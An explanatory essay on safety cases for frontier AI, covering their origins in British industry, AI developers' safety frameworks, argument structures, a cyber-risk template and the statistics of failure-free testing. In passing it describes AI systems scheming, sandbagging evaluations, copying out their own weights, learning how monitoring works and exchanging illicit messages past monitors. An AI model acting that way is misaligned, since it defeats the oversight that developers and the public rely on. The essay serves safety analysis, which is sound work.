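# Safety cases for AI systems: combining test results with an understanding of how the system works

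## What a safety case is and how the idea reached AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For decades, British engineers have written them for nuclear power stations, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. The system's developer or operator writes the case, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a regulator or company board uses the result to decide whether the system may go ahead. Since 2024, some AI developers have promised to write them for their most capable models.

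### Claim, argument, evidence and context

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must show clearly and convincingly that the system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. This usual definition comes from Defence Standard 00-56, in which the UK Ministry of Defence sets out how suppliers must manage the safety of military equipment. The ministry repeats it in its online guidance to project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). The case includes all the argument and evidence, which can be vast for a complex system. The document that people pass around and sign is the safety case report, which summarises the case at one stage of the project.

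The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a guide for the people responsible for the safety of British military aircraft, gives a simple example. The claim is that the aircrew are competent for their tasks. The argument is that they have passed the right training, fly often enough to stay in practice and are regularly assessed. Each of these is a smaller claim with its own evidence, such as course reports and instructors' certificates for the training, or logbooks for the practice. The context is the conditions of use that the claim assumes, including which aircraft the crew fly, which tasks they perform and where. A crew that is competent by day may need further training to fly with night-vision equipment, so a squadron that takes up night flying has to check whether the old argument still holds. Evidence can also go out of date, so the Authority wants proof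 that supervisors check the logbooks every month.

The Military Aviation Authority likens making a safety case to defending a client at trial. A defence lawyer cannot just hand the jury a stack of documents; she has to explain why they support her client's story. Unlike in a criminal court, though, the burden of proof is on the defence, because the system is presumed unsafe until its owner shows that it is safe. The Authority borrows a maxim from Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, that argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without argument is unexplained. The second half applies to AI developers, because a long table of test scores is unexplained evidence until someone argues why good scores on those tests mean that the model will do no serious harm in use.

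### From Windscale to the railways

The practice began with nuclear power. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament passed a Nuclear Installations Act in 1959 and revised it in 1965. The new licensing scheme required operators to produce a safety case. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six industries in Britain and found that accidents had also prompted several of the later adoptions.

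The deadliest of these happened on 6 July 1988, when an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators be required to submit a safety case for each of their installations, and 1992 regulations made this law. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the recommendation in full. Cullen saw the safety case primarily as a way for the company to assure itself that it had gone through its risks systematically, and only secondarily as a way to get the regulator's approval.

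Railways followed in 1994, after the King's Cross underground fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail disaster of 1988, while privatisation was splitting a national operator into many firms. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of its procurement in 1996. In January 2005 it stopped mandating specific processes and left suppliers to justify their systems by argument, as Hamilton describes in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*.

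Civil aviation only partly fits this pattern. The manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline each argue for the part of safety they are responsible for. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because commercial flying takes place in a stable, well-understood setting. Regulators certify the aircraft itself without requiring a safety case, as Sujan and colleagues point out, and airliners have extremely low accident rates.

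### Rules that prescribe and rules that ask for an argument

In most of these industries, the safety case replaced a rulebook. Until the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, British safety law consisted largely of measures for specific industries, which lawmakers added after accidents. One such rule might require every mine to have a means of escape. An inspector can easily check a rule like that and apply it to everyone alike, but the government has to know which measures work and keep the rules current as technology changes.

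Under a goal-setting regime, the regulator sets the required outcome and leaves the operator to show that it has achieved that outcome. In Britain, the required outcome is risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that goes back to a 1949 court case. The operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) weigh the two approaches for AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Safety cases leave room for new methods and put the work on the developer, who knows more about the system than the regulator does. But a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, its acceptance depends on the reviewer's judgement, and an inadequate one will sometimes pass. Regulators have made different choices. The United States had a prescriptive regime for offshore oil when the Deepwater Horizon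 rig exploded in 2010. Paterson reports in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* that the disaster brought calls for something closer to the British system.

Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation by safety case works better than regulation without it. Industries adopted the method because it seemed obvious that people reason better about safety when they have to write their reasoning down. A review of the British rules for major chemical sites found no direct evidence that they had reduced accident risk, and after an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the official reviewer sharply criticised how its safety case had been produced. Most practitioners still believe in safety cases. Evidence is lacking partly because major accidents are so rare that a change in their frequency would take a very long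 time to show, and the same will be true of the worst accidents that AI might cause.

### The vocabulary of AI development

The proposals for AI concern frontier models, general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced in existence. Developers train these models rather than programming them line by line. They start with a network that contains a vast number of adjustable values. A computer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and gradually adjusts the values so that the network predicts the text better. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. The model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it work through many steps towards a goal.

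Alignment is whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended. Good scores in training do not show that it does, because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, regardless of the reason.

Before release, the developer runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, especially dangerous skills such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Red-teamers act as adversaries and try to get around the safeguards. External deployment makes the model available to customers, while internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff, for example to write code for the next model.

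### Why AI strains the practice

An engineer who argues that a reactor is safe can point to design drawings, because someone chose each valve and can explain what it is for and how it might fail. An AI model's behaviour emerges from training as a whole, without anyone choosing its parts, and Buhl and colleagues describe frontier systems as complex and "not mechanistically understood". The developer has mostly test results instead of drawings, and how strongly they support a safety argument depends on how closely the tests resemble actual use.

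The Military Aviation Authority warns that a single claim of safety for all methods of employment in any environment is "simply unrealistic". Yet the developer of a general-purpose model has to claim something close to that, because huge numbers of people may use the model in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Buhl and colleagues accept that the context of a safety case will often be this open-ended, widespread use. Their sketch of a safety case limits the harms it covers rather than the uses. The developer argues only that the model is very unlikely to cause a disaster with a thousand or more deaths.

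The pace of AI development is another difficulty. A British public inquiry that began in 1983 took almost two years to examine an American reactor design, largely on the basis of one safety case. An AI company may release a new version of its model within weeks of the last. Buhl and colleagues suggest building a margin into the case, for instance to allow for a year's expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and preparing a new case once that margin has run out. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version gets a full new assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities and the company believes that these could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Both approaches require someone to judge how far the old evidence still applies to a new model.

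Buhl and colleagues see some of these difficulties as a reason to use safety cases. Experts have little confidence about which precise measures would make a frontier model safe, and the companies have most of the expertise, so a regulator who wrote fixed rules now might well lock in the wrong ones. This is a fair argument against fixed rules, but it does not show that developers can write a sound case. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

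### How the idea entered AI

In September 2023, AI companies began publishing what people in the field now call safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for measuring dangerous capabilities and responding to them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. That year, Clymer and colleagues set out the main kinds of argument that an AI safety case could use. In October, Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained how such a case would relate to the frameworks.

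A framework covers all of a company's models, whereas a safety case covers one. More importantly, a developer can follow its framework without having made a safety case. If the framework sets a capability threshold, the developer must still argue that a model below the threshold is safe enough to deploy.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for a model of that time, though they do not vouch for it even for near-term systems. The objective is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. They use an inability argument, that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. They break this argument down into a list of dangerous capabilities, and the evidence that the model lacks them comes from evaluations, outside red-teamers and forecasts of how much later improvements might increase its capabilities. No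 set of evaluations directly measures a probability that small, so the case depends almost entirely on the argument connecting the evidence to the objective.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024 because it expected the inability argument to stop working as models improved. It thought evaluations were enough to show that the models of the day lacked the capabilities for harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. For much more capable models, developers would need other evidence: theory and mathematics alongside experiments, a well-motivated red team's failure to break the safeguards, and facts about the company and how the model is used. AISI thought nobody could write full safety cases for such models yet, because they would have to assume the results of experiments that had not been done. It instead proposed safety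 case sketches, outlines that show which evidence is missing, so that researchers could start work on the gaps early.

It also hoped that sketches would reveal disagreements, such as whether capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to control them. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later post for the Institute by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, still listed basic unknowns, including how to specify the top-level claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument.

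Two companies had written the idea into their policies before AISI described its programme. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its rules for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind had made a safety case validated by a red team one of its levels of protection.

Google DeepMind gave the safety case a larger role in February 2025, when it tied safety cases to "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2025). Staff would write a safety case while developing the safeguards, and the company would release the model generally only if a corporate governance body reviewed and approved the case. In September, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced skill in machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2025).

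The newest version listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. In it, Google calls the safety case "supplemental" and uses it to inform its assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, for models that have reached a critical level. Google considers a model below every level on its list acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities for severe harm, which is an inability argument. When Google judges the risk of misuse, it may also consider what other public models can do. If similar models with few safeguards are already available, it reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. That may well be true, but the Ministry of Defence's definition requires a stronger claim, because a release can add little risk even when the total risk is already too high.

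Anthropic has changed course more sharply. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still rested on a 2023 public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy included a promise to pause if the company could not put such measures in place in time. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic described a requirement close to a safety case. Once its models crossed a threshold of ability in AI research, it had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explained how it had mitigated them.

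Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0. It now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July, keeps the Risk Reports and has a section on their external review. In an affirmative case, the company argued that it had dealt with particular risks from models past a threshold. In a Risk Report, it instead estimates how large the risk is, so a reader can accept the estimate and still think the risk is too high.

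## The claim and the argument that supports it

A developer who wants to argue that an AI system is safe enough first has to turn "safe enough" into claims that someone can check. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for doing this, modelled on older methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a machine could fail and what would happen if it did.

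### Six steps from the whole system to its parts

The developer begins by describing everything it wants to deploy, which Clymer and colleagues call the macrosystem. This includes people and ordinary software as well as AI models. OpenAI's macrosystem in 2024, for example, included millions of running copies of its GPT-4 model, the contractors who reviewed flagged outputs and the company's procedures for restricting the service. The developer also states which decision it wants a reviewer to approve, such as giving 1,000 trial users access through a chat interface, and the period the decision covers, called the deployment window. The top claim in *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* covers one year, after which a developer would need a new assessment to continue.

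Next, the developer lists the outcomes it has to rule out. Nobody can directly test the claim that a system will not cause a catastrophe, so Clymer and colleagues break it into narrower claims. One is that the AI systems will not develop weapons of mass destruction. Another is that the model's weights, the values set by training, will stay on the company's servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The claim about the weights splits again, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out itself.

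Some of these claims are about the AI's setting rather than its behavior. Whether a thief can steal the weights depends on the thief's skill and the company's computer security, and outside auditors can test the security by trying to break in. The developer may also assume that business customers who train the model further will follow the terms of service. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to justify such assumptions before it discusses the model, because much of the later argument depends on them. For instance, a company may plan to withdraw a model if it proves dangerous, but it cannot do so once someone else has the weights.

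A company may run too many copies of a model to analyse them all together, so the developer divides the macrosystem into subsystems. For example, an agent and a second model that checks its outputs would form one subsystem. For each subsystem, the developer looks for ways it could cause one of the listed outcomes on its own, and argues that the chance of this is acceptably low.

The final step assesses what the subsystems might do together. Many agents might attack the company's servers at once, leaving the staff no time to learn from the first attack. A large group might also design a weapon that no single agent could design. Or a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, might spread from agent to agent like a computer virus. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how the quality of the agents' research changes as their number grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and estimating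 how many illicit messages the agents could exchange before a monitor noticed. They admit that this step is much harder than assessing one subsystem. For example, it would be difficult to train a thousand AI systems to work together to take over a mock company in order to test whether they could.

An omission from the list of outcomes affects every later step. If nobody thought of a particular disaster, nobody will look for the subsystem that could cause it, and the finished argument will still look complete.

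### Giving the top claim a number

Clymer and colleagues' definition of a safety case requires the developer to show that the chance of a catastrophe during the deployment window is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%. They define a catastrophe as devastation of a stated size, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

Clymer and colleagues think that regulators should set lower probability thresholds for worse outcomes. They point to civil aviation, where international guidance grades the likelihood and severity of every risk on separate five-point scales and treats a severe outcome as acceptable only if it is very unlikely. AI harms might range from an accident that kills ten people to the permanent loss of human control over the future, so a single threshold could hardly suit them all.

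A developer can divide the threshold among the possible unacceptable outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% and the developer has listed four such outcomes. If it can show that each has a chance of at most 0.02%, then the chance that at least one happens is at most 0.08%, because it can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The remaining 0.02% is left for outcomes that nobody has thought of, though it is hard to see how anyone could show that this is enough.

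Within one threat, several things usually have to go wrong. If an AI system has a 1% chance of making a competent attempt to copy out the weights, and such an attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance of both is 0.02%, which just fits that threat's share of the budget. The general rule is P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B), where P(A | B) is the chance of A given B. A common mistake is to use P(A) instead of P(A | B). An AI system might be most likely to try to copy out the weights when it has found a hole in the monitoring, and then a success rate from routine tests would be much too low.

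The risk also depends on the number of subsystems. If each of *n* subsystems had an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a million subsystems, keeping this chance within a 0.1% threshold would require *p* to be no more than about one in a billion. Clymer and colleagues think this model is wrong, partly because a developer who catches one attempt will act to prevent others. In the extreme case, the developer takes all its AI systems offline as soon as it sees a clear attempt, so a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and is caught with probability *c*, the chance of catastrophe is *s* / (*s* + *c*). For example, it is 2% when *s* is 1% and *c* is 49%.

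In that example, half of all attempts neither succeed nor raise an alarm, and the AI systems might learn how the monitoring works from these attempts. The formula does not account for this learning because it treats every attempt as independent. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the AI systems a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed.

Other researchers avoid numbers altogether. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, make the top claim that there is no unacceptable cyber risk, and leave someone else to decide what is acceptable. They thought that nobody could yet reliably convert a score on a set of hacking puzzles into a probability of disaster, and that a numerical threshold would suggest more rigour than the methods had. They acknowledge that a qualitative claim leaves a lot of room for interpretation.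 A developer and a critic could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the claim is true.

### Drawing the argument and recording the doubts

Safety engineers usually draw a large argument as a diagram, so that a reviewer can see which claim depends on which. Clymer and colleagues use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", the reasoning that splits it into smaller goals is a "strategy", and a piece of evidence is a "solution". Separate symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications. For example, a strategy of treating outside thieves and AI systems separately might split the goal that the weights stay on the servers into two smaller goals. The solution for the goal about thieves might be the report of the auditors who tried to break in. GSN is common in British defence. *Clear,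 Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of the country's military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

Goemans and colleagues prefer Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), which has fewer symbols and is easier for newcomers to read. They rely mainly on two kinds of argument. A decomposition splits a claim into parts. For instance, the claim that a model poses no cyber risk can be split into claims that it poses none through each of the main methods of attack. A substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, the claim that a model can't find security flaws in real software can be replaced with the claim that it fails to find them in a test.

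Both kinds of argument depend on a further claim, which CAE users draw at the side of the diagram. The decomposition works only if the list of attack methods is complete, and the substitution works only if the test resembles reality. An author can easily leave such claims unstated in a prose report. In a diagram, a reviewer can see which of them have no evidence beneath them and question those.

A diagram can also be falsely reassuring. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the Nimrod crash, criticised consultants for producing charts that could be yards long and had become an end in themselves. He also warned that people who start with the goal of showing that an aircraft is acceptably safe may just collect support for a conclusion they have already assumed.

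Defeaters are one protection against this. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong, and the author draws it next to the item it challenges. For example, Goemans and colleagues include a plan to take a model offline if it proves dangerous, and attach the defeater that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. They expect a full safety case to state what the developer has done about each defeater, though they leave several of their own unanswered. They also want a way to rank defeaters so that reviewers can focus on those most likely to make the argument fail.

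Some safety engineers give defeaters a much larger role. In eliminative argumentation, the author lists reasons to doubt each claim and becomes more confident in it by ruling them out. In Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, authors also search for defeaters and record those they have resolved, so reviewers can see which doubts they considered.

### Reasons to expect safety

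Clymer and colleagues sort the reasons a developer might give for expecting an AI system to be safe into four categories, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm says it is safe (deference to AI advisers). In a control argument, the developer argues that monitoring and other restrictions would stop the system from causing a catastrophe even if it tried.

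An inability argument depends on proxy tasks, which are safe tests that stand in for dangerous activities. Instead of asking a model to make a biological weapon, testers might ask it questions about the steps involved. The argument has six premises:

- A red team has identified strategies by which users or AI systems could cause the unacceptable outcomes.
- A model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies.
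- The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the tasks.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model will remain unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment window, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
- The red team is nearly as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI systems are.

The premise about fine-tuning may not hold. Testers usually do the tasks themselves and train the model to imitate them, but the model might be able to do a task only in a way that the human examples don't show. There may also be too few examples, or the model may be sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers did not understand well when the method could be trusted.

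They still think tests of dangerous capabilities can be strong evidence of safety if the model fails by a wide margin. But they doubt that the argument will hold as AI systems become more capable. A system that could do half of the intellectual work in a large economy would probably have some of the abilities on any list of dangerous ones, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running.

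A trustworthiness argument has only two premises. The first is that the developer has reliably tested the system's behaviour in a wide variety of circumstances and found that it always has some property, such as following the developer's rules, that would prevent the unacceptable outcomes. The second is that the system will keep that property throughout the deployment window. The second premise is hard to support because of distribution shift. Millions of users may together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did. The system may also encounter a "black swan", an input that triggers catastrophic behaviour but is so rare that no tester tried it.

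Clymer and colleagues describe two ways to strengthen this premise. In one, the developer has several models check each other's work and trains them so that they rarely make the same mistake. A disaster would then require all of them to fail at once, so the developer lists what could cause that. The models might share a weakness because they learned from similar data, one jailbreak might work on all of them, or someone might have planted a hidden trigger during training. They might also be scheming and waiting for a chance to all misbehave together. The developer tries to rule out the other causes and then argues separately that the models are not scheming. Clymer and colleagues rate this argument as moderately strong, because nobody can be sure that the list of causes is complete.

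The other way applies when people cannot check the system's work, such as a thousand pages of technical research. It comes from a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The developer would examine the system's internal computations to find out what it believes, then show that it believes its actions will not lead to bad outcomes. The developer would also have to show that the system is well enough informed for its beliefs to be worth relying on. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, no experiment had definitively located a belief inside a language model.

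Deference would come last, once AI systems and their surroundings had become too complex for people to assess. Its premises are that the AI advisers can judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers, and that they consistently give their best judgement. The developer can test the advisers' ability on questions that people can answer. Showing that the advisers are honest requires a trustworthiness argument about them, so the difficulties of trustworthiness arguments remain. Clymer and colleagues propose proceeding in small stages, with trusted systems helping to build and check slightly more capable ones, so that no stage involves an extreme distribution shift. However, an adviser with an undetected flaw may approve a successor that shares it.

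### A worked example: helping an amateur hacker

Goemans and colleagues published their template for an inability argument in November 2024, when developers relied largely on such arguments. The template concerns the risk that a model will significantly increase the harm from cyberattacks.

Goemans and colleagues begin with a threat model, which consists of an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a person with no technical expertise uses the AI to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. They deliberately choose an easy threat. If the model cannot make an amateur as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up, they think it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That may not hold, because a model that is little use to an amateur might still let an expert attack ten times as many targets. They recognise this gap and call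 for more research into how AI could make attacks larger or more frequent without making the attacker more skilled.

The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. A computer can mark them by checking whether the player has found the string. One set tests whether the model can find security flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. To set the pass mark, the testers need to know how amateurs and apprentices do on the same puzzles with only an internet search. They then test the model in several ways, for example by letting it work alone as an agent or giving it to human volunteers as an assistant.

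If the model scores no higher than the apprentices did, the developer concludes that the model cannot raise an amateur to an apprentice's level, and that this threat model is therefore not a concern. The developer repeats the exercise for the other threat models. Together, the results are meant to support the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattacks. The developer then adds arguments about new kinds of attack to reach the claim about cyber risk as a whole.

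Each step in the argument from the puzzles to that claim can fail. A company in a hurry to release its model may choose puzzles that the model does badly on. Volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than real criminals. Goemans and colleagues say the core challenge is perhaps completeness, because nobody knows whether the list of threat models includes everything that matters.

The premise most likely to fail in the single line of argument from the puzzles to the amateur hacker is probably that the testers elicited as much from the model as an attacker would. Better prompts, extra tools and fine-tuning can dramatically improve a model's performance. A hostile government may have a private collection of security flaws to train the model on, and people who discover a better technique may keep it to themselves. New techniques also appear after testing, so the premise may be true on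 the day of release and false six months later, even if nobody has changed the model.

Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the pass mark low enough to allow for such improvements. This works well for a model that fails even the easy puzzles. As models improve, the margin between their scores and the pass mark shrinks, and a score just below the pass mark gives little reassurance even if the testers made no mistakes.

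New kinds of attack are even harder to test for, because a developer can't write a puzzle for an attack no one has imagined. The template instead relies on evidence that the developer will monitor for such attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case if one appears, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

### The objection from York

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safe autonomous systems and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. recommend safety cases partly because dangerous industries have used them for decades. Feakins et al. argue that this recommendation does not hold if the AI version leaves out the methods those industries use.

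Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases often start too late. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Tests, such as those on how the engines cope with bird strikes, are only one part of the argument for its safety. In much of the AI literature, the developer finishes the model, looks for dangerous behaviour, finds none and concludes that the model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues think that no other safety-critical industry would accept this. They want the safety case to begin with decisions about what data to train on, or even whether to build a particular type of model, and to continue until the model is retired.

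These decisions should follow from a hazard analysis. In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and the risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. Engineers look for hazards early and eliminate those they can. They make the others less likely or less damaging, record what they did, and leave a named person to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

Most writers on AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, which Feakins and colleagues find inconsistent. They ask whether a wrong goal learned in training counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. They have a point, because the same fault might first show up as excessive flattery, and a developer who lists only catastrophes might not record it.

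They also criticize how the template treats new cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues place the three pieces of evidence about monitoring and response directly beneath the claim, with no argument in between. This omission matters because the missing argument would have to be that the developer will notice and stop any new kind of attack before it does unacceptable harm. Evidence that a company has good monitoring does not address a defeater that Goemans and colleagues themselves list, that the harm could happen faster than anyone can respond.

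Feakins and colleagues present their own case study in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two events, help with weapons of mass destruction and "deceptive alignment", a term close in meaning to "scheming". For each event, they argue separately about the controls during development, at deployment and after deployment.

The paper also shows how the reasoning about weapons might go. A model learns about weapons from its training text, which is too vast for the developer to remove every relevant passage. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Someone then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

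This shows a reviewer more about the developer's decisions than a table of test scores would. But Feakins and colleagues do not estimate how much each measure reduces the risk, so a reader cannot tell whether the result is safe enough. They also treat extreme harms too briefly. They note that the severity of human extinction might be infinite, and suggest that the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable" helps. But no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so under that test a company could never stop adding safeguards.

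In 2025, Habli and six colleagues set out a wider approach called the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case covers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case lets a reviewer trace how its technical, social and ethical parts fit together, and a grounded case follows established safety practice, including attention to context. Habli and his colleagues intend the approach for narrow AI as well as general-purpose models. They treat a frontier model's dangerous capabilities as one part of a case about the whole system and its use.

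Some of the York criticism is too sweeping. In their post for AISI, Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case that evolves throughout development. Engineers could consult it when deciding, for example, whether to train a model to refuse questions about robbing a bank. Goemans and colleagues present their template as one part of a larger case and recommend standard hazard analyses to check that the list of risks is complete. AISI says that a full safety case for a current system would also cover the organisation's safety culture and staff training.

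Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this work but think it lacks detail. They single out a 2025 paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, also called *Safety Cases*, for implying that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. This criticism seems right, since a careless company is surely more dangerous when its models are more powerful.

The main objection matters more for some kinds of argument than for others. If a model cannot cause a catastrophe, it makes little difference how carefully anyone built it. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that is unlikely to cause one. But if a model could do great harm and has behaved well in every test, the developer needs a reason to expect the good behaviour to continue, and the absence of faults at release is a weak reason.

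It is less clear that a record of development would supply that reason. AI developers know which data they removed and what behaviour they rewarded, but unlike aircraft engineers they have no established theory of how these choices affect the finished system, and mostly find out by testing it. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They want safety cases to include development decisions like this one, but the evidence that it worked came from tests.

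## What a run of passed tests can prove

A developer who finds scheming in 1% of tests can count the failures. For the worst outcomes the count is usually zero, and the developer has to decide how much evidence of safety that provides. Engineers have applied old, simple statistics to this question for aircraft software and driverless cars, and both times they found that testing alone would take far too long to establish the safety they wanted.

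### From a clean run to a failure rate

Suppose that a model fails each task with probability *p*, and that one failure makes another no more likely. The chance that it passes *n* tasks in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a long clean run would take extraordinary luck, so a tester can rule out any value of *p* that makes the run too unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%. The largest *p* that survives is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

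*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For large *n* it is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

3,000 tests without a failure support the claim that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million tasks takes about 3 million tests without a failure. If customers give the model 100 million tasks a day, even that rate allows about 100 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, as many tasks as customers give the model in three days.

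The 95% means that a model whose failure rate is at the limit would pass such a run only 5% of the time. A company that tried out 20 of these models should expect one to pass. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit, because that also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster to show by testing alone that a model meets Buhl and colleagues' target of less than a one in ten million chance of disaster per year.

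### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not extravagant. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that barely met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and an aircraft has many such systems.

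They then worked out what an observer could conclude from seeing no failures. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for *t* hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer can accept less testing only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence.

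Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years, but they thought few projects could afford more than ten copies.

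AI developers are better off in this respect because they can run many copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for an exception of this kind. If a system receives only one input a day in use, and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, a little over a year of testing is enough. But the tester must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing the answer.

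Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

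Passed tests may be able to support more modest reliability targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

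Driverless cars raise the same problem. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven itself about 1.3 million miles in six years.

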